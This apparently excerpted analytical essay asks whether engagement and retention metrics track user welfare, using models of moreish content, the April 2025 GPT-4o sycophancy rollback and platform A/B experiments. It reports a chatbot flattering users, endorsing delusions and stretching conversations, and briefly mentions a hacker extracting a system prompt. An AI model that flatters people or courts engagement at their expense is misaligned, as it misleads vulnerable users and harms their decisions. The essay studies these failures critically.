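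- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user continues without making a decision. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.

The reflective self wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it gets nothing from further items, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted items on average, each at a cost of W. The expected session length T and net welfare S are therefore:

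T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

S = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all. It foresees the unwanted items and stays away if S would be negative.

The table uses v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1, so the user wants two items per visit. It shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| p | Items per visit | Net welfare |
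|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then the user quits. A platform that maximizes session length will settle at p = 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting.

Longer sessions can equally reflect higher welfare. If the platform leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.75, because the content holds the user's real interest for longer, the average session has four items and welfare doubles to 8. With q at 0.5 and p at two-thirds, the average session also has four items, but welfare is 2. The platform can't distinguish these cases from session length alone.

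Moreish content isn't always harmful either. Suppose items are more enjoyable the more moreish they are, so that v = 3 + p, with q and W as in the table. Welfare then rises slightly until p reaches about 0.29 and falls afterwards, while sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.85, where welfare is again zero.

Engagement can mislead even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. If v falls from 3 to 1.5 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the user watches four items instead of two and gets half the benefit. An assistant that spreads one answer over four messages would have the same effect. But they also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

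Retention is more informative than session length in this model because the reflective self decides whether to visit. A return means the user expects to be at least as well off with the platform as without it, but it doesn't show by how much. In the table, the same user returns whether welfare is 4 or 0.

Retention is more sensitive when users differ. Suppose that time elsewhere is worth 1 per item to half the users and 1.5 to the rest. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the second group quits, while those who remain go from three items per visit to five. As with Meta's engagement depth, an average over active users would look like success although half the users have left, so Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest counting active users as well. That count would show the departures but not the fall in welfare from 3 to 1 among those who stayed, because all of them still return.

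Developers can look for moreishness directly. The researchers suggest inserting breaks into a feed, which give the reflective self a chance to decide whether to stay. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they had probably stopped wanting to be there. Developers could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed.

The basic model fits a video feed better than a conversation, because someone talking to an assistant has to write the next message. In the researchers' second version, the user picks each item from several options. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but a preview of any option can hook it again. If each of three options has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An assistant that ends its answers with three suggested questions may work similarly, though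 nobody can calculate p for a real product from this theory.

The model's most generous assumption is that the reflective self correctly predicts its welfare before each visit. The model also assumes that users never change, so they can't form habits. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge this and cite research on digital addiction which suggests that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. Someone who misjudges how a visit will affect them, or who visits out of habit, can keep returning to a product that makes them worse off.

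### The case for trusting retention

Users can give a thumbs-up with no effort, before acting on the answer, whereas returning takes time and sometimes a paid subscription. After a month, they also know which recipes worked and which code ran. Retention includes the many people who never rate anything, and it relies on users' own judgment of what is good for them instead of the developer's. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from their choices. This inference is valid for retention if people learn from repeated use what a product is worth to them, can leave when it is worth too little, and decide on reflection whether to return.

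People learn from bad answers when the results are frequent and easy to see. A programmer whose code keeps failing will soon look for another tool. Learning is much harder when the advice concerns a single large decision, because someone who quits a job on an AI's advice will never find out how their life would have gone if they had stayed. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who had adopted a false belief still approved of their conversations at above-average rates, and people in that position have no reason to leave. Rare failures also have little effect on retention. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, most users will never see one, and the return rate will barely change even if everyone who sees one quits.

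Some users can leave more easily than others. A casual user of a free chat app can try a rival within a minute, but a company that has built its software around one model can't switch that quickly, and neither can an employee who has to use whatever the company bought. Switching also helps only if a better assistant exists. If every assistant flatters its users, a person who wants honest advice gains nothing by switching, and steady retention across the industry would not reveal the problem.

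Researchers at Meta defend the idea that long-run returns reflect considered choices. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that users in the earlier model either come or stay away, when in reality people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. In their own model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user comes back. Part of the increase comes from impulse and fades quickly, while the part that comes from real benefit fades slowly:

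return rate = base rate + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)), with b₁ > b₂

The sum runs over past visits, and t is the time since each one. The values a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly impulse and benefit draw the user back, and b₁ and b₂ measure how fast those effects fade. If the effect of impulse halves every day and the effect of benefit halves every two weeks, then after two weeks half the effect of benefit is left but less than a ten-thousandth of the effect of impulse. Late returns would then reflect benefit almost entirely. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects, so a platform could recommend what benefits people rather than what they return to on impulse.

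The proof depends on impulse fading faster than real benefit. That is plausible for clickbait, which people tire of, but a habit or an attachment built up over months may fade as slowly as real benefit, and the method would then count it as benefit. Agarwal and colleagues allow for some impulsive returns but leave long-term addiction out of their model. They also tested the method only on synthetic data, so how well it would separate impulse from benefit in real users is unknown.

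## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which both signals favoured

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people. In an A/B test before the release, users had liked this version's answers, and OpenAI employees later told the *New York Times* that those users were also more likely to come back each day. If that is right, retention did not correct the error in users' momentary approval.

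### How the update passed its tests

For each update to GPT-4o, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and included the additional reward from thumbs ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

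Testing each change separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the honest answer to the user who wants to quit their job leads the flattering one by 0.3 points of total reward, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06.

The engineers made many candidate versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed what happened next for the *Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI first kept the handful of candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, rather than harm to someone who asks for advice and gets flattery. OpenAI had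 researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then tried the remaining candidates on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has written that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but has not revealed how often they came back.

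OpenAI also runs a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model at length and judge whether it feels right. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH. One member told the *Times* that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

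In OpenAI's milder account, some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. By the employees' account, however, the company overruled a correct diagnosis rather than a vague unease.

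OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how developers train models, thought the mistake was understandable. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimated that a developer checks hundreds of measurements before a release. Nearly all of them looked good for HH, and researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a gut feeling.

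### Complaints and rollback

Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model encouraged someone who felt like both a god and a prophet. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and the model said it was proud of them. People post the worst answers, so these examples don't show how common bad answers were.

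Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old instructions, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from the instructions rather than the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a version trained without that reward.

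Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *Times* that OpenAI restored a version called GG, which it had released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says the restored version was from November 2024. The *Times* account is probably right, since OpenAI described the restored model as the previous version.

GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept it anyway because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. In March, before HH was released, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback therefore removed the most conspicuous flattery but left a milder form in place.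 If GG was the comparison version in the A/B test, as the current model usually is, the test compared two sycophantic models and users preferred the more sycophantic one.

### Competing accounts of the cause

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

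The programmer Simon Willison, who had called this post "relatively thin", welcomed the much fuller account that OpenAI published on May 2 (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI named the thumbs reward and set new rules for releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a model for bad behavior even when its A/B results looked good. The list of fixes doesn't repeat the first post's promise about long-term satisfaction. That may be an omission, but the two posts imply different remedies. The first assumes that users would have judged the model correctly if OpenAI had collected their feedback for longer, while the second lets OpenAI's staff overrule users' judgment.

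*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, described an older and much larger use of approval. It reported that a shift toward user feedback in training had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the longer text of the article, which Low (2025) reposted on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on a distilled record of which answers people chose. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

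LUPO helps explain why GG was sycophantic. GG came out before the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that reward can't be the only cause of the sycophancy, although OpenAI's second post reads as if it had upset a sound model. According to people who worked on the model, engineers had relied on users' preferences in developing GPT-4o and kept doing so in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The *Journal* doesn't report how much weight LUPO had in GG or HH.

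The same people said that early versions trained heavily on these signals had hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They may have improved in ways the internal tests didn't cover, such as clearer writing, or they may have mainly learned what people like to read.

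OpenAI's A/B tests couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because they calculated a "win rate" from the same kind of comparison. One person who worked on the model said that a developer can train a model to copy users' preferences and then "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

Users who vote in head-to-head comparisons also have a personal stake in the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The user who wants to quit their job tomorrow would like to hear that they are right, while a paid annotator comparing the same two answers has no personal stake in the decision.

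### Why people came back to HH

If short-term feedback was at fault, a slower signal should have disagreed with it. Instead, the reported return rate agreed with the votes.

The report about return rates rests on the four unnamed employees, and the *Times* published no figure, test length or margin of error from them, so the difference could have been tiny or due to chance. Other evidence makes the report plausible. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said on the record that the company pays attention to whether users return. Schechner and colleagues also quote one unnamed person who worked on the model as saying that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in engagement, which OpenAI tracked on dashboards of daily active users. But the number of daily users can rise because new people join as well as because existing users stay. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026)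 reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, which may yield better evidence.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagreed, and wrote that the leading people he had talked to who train models' behavior did not have retention "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. (The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* calls them the decisive measure, a stronger claim than the *Times* article makes.) Both reports can be true, because the people who design rewards are not necessarily the people who choose what to release. But if a company repeatedly releases the candidate with the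 best return rate and builds on its recipe, its models will drift toward whatever brings people back, even if no reward measures retention.

One explanation for the return rate is that the test was too short. People might enjoy flattery for a week and tire of it after a month, in which case OpenAI's first diagnosis was right and a longer test would have helped. But the users who hated HH complained within two days, and some other users kept returning for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back daily through the spring and summer, for many hours a day, to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions. The reporters found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases aren't evidence about the average user, but for people in that state a longer test would only have recorded more returns.

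A second possibility is that people returned because they had become attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*, describes a lawsuit by the family of Austin Gordon. The family alleges that he stopped using ChatGPT for several days during that change and was relieved when GPT-4o came back. He later killed himself. If the family's account is accurate, a retention count would have recorded his return as a success for GPT-4o.

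But strong attachment is probably too rare to explain much of HH's lead. Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of people had such relationships with a model, and OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose 40% of users return on a given day, and HH made that 0.15% return every day. Their return rate would rise by 60 percentage points, but the overall rate would rise by only 0.0015 × 60, or 0.09 points. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that would take about 4.7 million users per group, almost 1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described its test group only as a small number of users.

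OpenAI's 0.15% comes from conversations after the release of GPT-5, which was less flattering than GPT-4o, so the share may have been higher under GPT-4o. OpenAI's later figure for daily use of GPT-4o is an even poorer guide to that share. In early 2026, shortly before OpenAI retired the model, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). By then it was no longer the default, and OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so most users who might have preferred it could not choose it.

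A milder and more common effect than dependence could have raised retention more. Someone who doesn't depend on the app can still enjoy a warm reply and be slightly more inclined to open it the next day. HH's tendency to prolong conversations may also have raised retention by leaving people with something to come back to.

It is also possible that most users liked HH and a vocal minority hated it. An A/B test measures an average, which can rise while some users are badly served. If the return rate starts at 40%, then rises to 41% for nine users in ten and falls to 35% for the rest, the average still rises to 40.4%. Lambert similarly suggested that the new model might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI could have checked by splitting the results by type of conversation. It conceded in its account that the A/B tests did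 not show in enough detail how the model performed on sycophancy.

Complaints were a better guide than either signal in April, but they are no more reliable in general. In August, Fortune (2025) reported, users protested that GPT-5 was too cold. OpenAI gave way both times, withdrawing a model that was too flattering and later restoring one that many people missed for its warmth. The volume of complaints shows that some people care a great deal, but not how many do or whether the model gives them good advice.

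The release may have changed how people reacted to the flattery. A test user whom HH called a genius had no reason to suspect that it said this to everyone. Once HH was public, people could compare screenshots and see that others got the same compliments, which made them worth less. This effect would explain how the same answers could do well in private tests and badly in public, but no published test separates it from a difference between average and vocal users.

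OpenAI and the *Times* agree on one explanation, the lack of a sycophancy test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. The missing test explains why OpenAI had no measurement that contradicted the A/B results, but not why users returned. If they returned because they enjoyed flattery, the A/B results would have been just as favourable with a sycophancy test in place. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to give more weight to the A/B results or to the sycophancy test.

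OpenAI's handling of GG suggests how hard that decision can be. The company put GG back into service after learning of the problem, because it was better at math, science and coding. A sycophancy score would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to give up those gains when the score was bad. On May 2, OpenAI promised to block releases for bad behavior, which addresses this, but the company still decides for itself when behavior is bad enough.

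Developers also can't simply rely on expert testers. The testers were right about HH, but OpenAI has not said how often they object to a model that turns out to be fine, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no objection from them to GG. The Model Behavior team had itself spent years making ChatGPT warmer. HH stood out because it went much further in a single step, but a team that compares each version with the last may not notice a gradual drift.

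## What search and recommendation platforms found when they compared signals

Outsiders can't check how closely retention followed approval in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, but search engines, video sites and social networks have compared such signals for more than a decade, and some of their results are public. They show that people may use a product more in the first weeks because it got worse, and may keep returning for things they say they don't want.

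### More searches from worse results

In an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that people searched again when the first results didn't help, and clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant by comparison. Bing's long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a great improvement.

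Kohavi and his co-authors split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the experimenters decide how many users each group has, so that number can't show whether a change is good. Queries per session are ambiguous, because they may rise when people are struggling and fall when they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, assuming that satisfied users come back more often.

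Suppose someone visits Bing ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. If worse results raise the average to 2.3 queries per visit but reduce visits to an average of 9.6 a month, the total rises 10%, to about 22, even though the person visits 4% less often.

Kohavi and his co-authors expected poor results to drive people away, just as a shop that raises its prices may earn more for a while and then lose customers, but the bug experiment did not itself show this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes evidence from a later experiment in which Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users put more effort into the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

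### Effects that take months to appear

Google's search-ads group studied how people learn to ignore ads. If users see more ads for several months, they immediately click more because there are more ads to click on, and their willingness to click on any given ad slowly changes. The slow change is usually much smaller, and the immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system, so a simple comparison with a control group can't separate the two.

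Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure what people learn during a treatment. One is to end the treatment and show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from that learning, but researchers can't see it until the treatment ends.

The other solution gives results along the way. Google recognizes a browser by its cookie, a small file that a website stores in it. Each day, the researchers randomly pick a new set of cookies from a pool that normally gets the ordinary ads, and give them the changed ads for that day only. They compare this set with cookies that have had the changed ads all along. Both sets get the same ads that day, so a difference in clicking reflects the different ads they got before.

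*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. The paper attributes this to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited. The paper acknowledges that a short A/B test might have supported showing more ads.

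Google measured clicks on ads, not whether people returned to the search engine. But its results show how a short test can mislead by ending before people have learned what to expect from the product. This learning can take longer than the three months or so that a typical Google study lasted. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the radio service Pandora, which found that changing the number of ads could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

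Effects on retention are slow too. Workshop participants said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as at Google, the share of it visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t ÷ 30)

A test measures 15% of the effect after one week and 28% after two. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a one-week test needs about 45 times as many users as one that could measure the full effect.

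Facebook's data scientists sent one group of users only the most relevant notifications, such as those a model expected users to give the top score in a survey (quoted in *Analytics at Meta*, 2023). These users received only a few notifications and at first used Facebook less. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended above that of the comparison group. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, and a test that short would have counted against the change.

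The experiment changed both the number of notifications and their selection, so it can't show which change brought people back. Work at Instagram suggests that many notifications have little effect on what users do. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram's engineers stopped choosing notifications by how likely users were to click on them and instead estimated how much each one would change what the user did. Someone who was about to open the app anyway may click on a notification that made no difference. With the new method, Instagram sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

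### How often the direction changes

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants did not consider them a widespread problem and thought the public literature overstates them because reversals make interesting stories. Netflix compared the launch decisions it would have made after two weeks and after two months in 200 A/B tests, and the decisions agreed 95% of the time. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

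Bing's faulty ranker is compatible with that finding. Bing counted queries when it should have counted visits, a problem that a developer can fix by choosing a better metric. In a reversal, one measurement changes direction over time, so the developer has to wait to discover it.

The reassuring figures may also leave out some reversals. Two months is too short to reveal an effect that takes a year to appear. Teams also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so long-running experiments are not a random sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

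Workshop participants named three areas where reversals are more likely: pricing, games that push players hard to spend money, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. The last is the most relevant to assistants. A quality signal here is a score for a post or video that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as an estimate of whether it is clickbait.

The table shows how effects developed in experiments that platforms tracked for longer than usual. The effects reversed in the first three, which involve quality or relevance.

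| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from its ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sends fewer, more relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
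| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| YouTube diversifies its recommendations | More people watch each day | The increase grows over more than four months |

### How often quality signals raised retention

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* concludes that giving weight to quality in a ranking "often" raises long-term retention, but it gives no figure for how often. The conclusion rests on the experience of 18 workshop participants from seven large platforms and other organizations, who generally believed that many kinds of quality signal have this effect. The public evidence is mainly the first two experiments in the table, which report activity and watch time rather than the share of people who came back.

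Platforms give quality substantial weight anyway, but this doesn't prove that quality raises retention. The review notes that platforms may also do this to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, or for ethical reasons.

The 2026 workshop supports the conclusion but adds little independent evidence, because its report shares four authors with the earlier review and cites the same two experiments. The workshop did draw on more platforms, and its participants agreed that quality is one of the few areas where an early loss of engagement can turn into a gain.

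Recent experiments, however, show that engagement and return can also rise together. In 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain* reported on a test at Pinterest of recommendations designed around the items that people save and come back to. Saves rose by 0.94%, and the number of active users rose by about a ninth as much, 0.1%.

The kind of engagement seems to matter more than the amount. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the strongest predictors of retention, while heavy but shallow browsing was often misleading. People also returned sooner after longer sessions. When sessions were split at five minutes, the median gap was about 2.2 hours. These are correlations, and someone who loves the product will both stay longer and return sooner. Still, the contrast with Bing makes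 sense, because a long session may be a good sign when people come to browse but can mean failure when they come to find one thing.

### What people watched and what they said about it

YouTube changed what it optimized more than once. According to the review, it maximized clicks until 2012, then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Viewers click before seeing the video, so a misleading title can get a click even from someone who leaves after ten seconds. Watch time at least measures how long viewers stay once they see what the video is.

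But watch time doesn't show whether someone was glad to see a video or just couldn't stop watching it. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe this problem in terms of impulsive and reflective selves. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers what they thought of particular videos. One version of the survey offered five answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", and four were favorable. Platforms struggle to get people to choose anything below 4 on an ordinary five-point scale, so they need several degrees of praise to tell videos apart.

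YouTube then trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and used the predictions in its ranking. Platforms typically show such surveys to a random sample of users, which avoids the self-selection in likes and thumbs ratings. But the predictions are weak. One platform, which the review doesn't name, reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so the model explained only about 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve millions of recommendations slightly on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person will value a particular video.

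The review's opening summary lists surveys among the signals that can increase retention, but its detailed discussion makes this less certain. According to that discussion, several platforms had found at least one survey model that correlated with retention, but other models had not correlated with it, and there is no clear public evidence. There is a reported gain in retention from YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, but not from its move to surveys.

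In 2020, Facebook found a conflict between users' judgments of posts and how often they opened Facebook. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe experiments based on a survey that asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict these judgments and moved posts that it predicted users would call bad lower in people's feeds. People saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often.

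The team wrote in an internal summary that the drop had "motivated us to try a different approach". A second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told the *New York Times* that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

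Bing had adopted sessions as a measure because they were less likely to mislead than queries. At Facebook, sessions fell in tests of a change that reduced posts users themselves had called harmful, and the drop counted against the change. The survey didn't ask whether a post was good for the user, so people may have enjoyed posts that they thought were bad for society. The drop might also have been temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted trashy videos. Roose and colleagues don't report how long the tests ran or how large the drop was.

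The wording of such questions affects the answers. Workshop participants often got quite different results when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the company used the survey partly to justify a judgment it had already made.

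### Twitter's ranking and its users' stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences without Twitter's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

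Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. In a 2022 study that the review cites, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. But participants in the audit rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower.

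If ratings followed a normal distribution, users would rate a random tweet from the engagement ranking above a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be 45%. The engagement ranking therefore did slightly better than the chronological feed overall, but an average over all tweets doesn't show that it did worse on political ones.

The engagement ranking favored tweets that were angrier and more hostile toward the other political side. The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that the participant had judged. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement ranking.

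This finding limits what surveys can fix, because people who stop to think about what they want may still prefer to hear that they are right. The third feed drew on only 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so it may have had few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey. The audit looked at only one point in time, so it can't show whether people would value either feed more after a year.

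Ranking changes affect the results of broader surveys even less. The review cites a Facebook test in which a major ranking change, intended to promote meaningful social interaction, raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that went without it for six months. Answers to questions about individual posts change much more readily, but they reveal less about people's lives.

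### From ranking posts to answering requests

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that developers may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's model or system prompt, though they cite no experiment with a chatbot. Search is the closest comparison because its users also come with a request. When an assistant misunderstands a question, the user will send a second message to explain it again, so a developer who counts messages can repeat Bing's mistake. Counting conversations per user would help, as counting sessions did, but it is less reliable for an assistant because people may also start conversations for company or reassurance, not only to finish a task.

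The quality experiments also depend on users noticing that something is bad. Bing's users could see that the search results didn't answer their question, and people who click on a misleading title find out within seconds, so they eventually come back less. A person whom an assistant has flattered into quitting their job may never recognize the advice as bad. The platform results are therefore a reason to expect retention to fall when an assistant's code doesn't run, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fall when the assistant is sycophantic.

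Ranking systems can also use information that assistants don't have. Thousands of people see the same post, so a platform can score it once and check the score against many reactions. An internal Facebook study found that comments that appealed to people across the political spectrum tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and usually nobody else sees it. Developers could show answers to people with no stake in the question, but they would need users' consent to share real conversations or would have to use artificial ones.

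Long comparisons are also harder for AI developers to run. Facebook could switch off a few ranking signals for a random group and leave them off for two years. To test a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way, a developer would have to train a second version of every new model without that reward and keep serving it to the same users. A change to the system prompt is much easier to test, because the developer can withhold the new instructions from some users while everyone gets the same model.

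Surveys of single answers are easier to apply to AI. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether an answer had been worth their time, and train a model to predict the replies, as YouTube did for videos. Negative reactions may also be useful, despite being rare. Facebook users gave them only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company used light negative feedback, such as closing a post, to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%.

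But if an assistant's users resemble those in the Twitter audit, they may ask for fewer unpleasant answers and fewer that contradict them. Developers would also have to wait before asking users about advice, since users can't judge it until they see how it turned out.

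## Predicting long-run effects from short-run data: the surrogate index

A developer may have two weeks to decide whether to release a new model, but the outcome it cares about, such as whether users are still there after a year, takes much longer to observe. However, the developer has records of people who joined long ago, which show how users' behavior in their first weeks was related to whether they stayed.

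*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine such records with a short experiment to estimate the long-run effect of the treatment tested, and what has to be true for the estimate to be right.

### From early behavior to a forecast

The method needs two datasets. The historical one contains each past user's early behavior S (such as active days in the first week), pre-existing characteristics X (such as country), and long-run outcome Y (such as whether they were active on day 90). The A/B test dataset contains S and X for current users, along with W, which is 1 for users of the new model and 0 for users of the old one. It lacks Y because day 90 hasn't arrived.

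The analyst then takes three steps:

1. Fit a model to the historical data that predicts the outcome from early behavior and characteristics, h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the average outcome among past users with behavior s and characteristics x, and it is called the surrogate index.
2. Calculate h for every user in the A/B test.
3. Subtract the average for the old model from the average for the new one:

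estimated effect = mean of h(S, X) where W = 1 − mean of h(S, X) where W = 0

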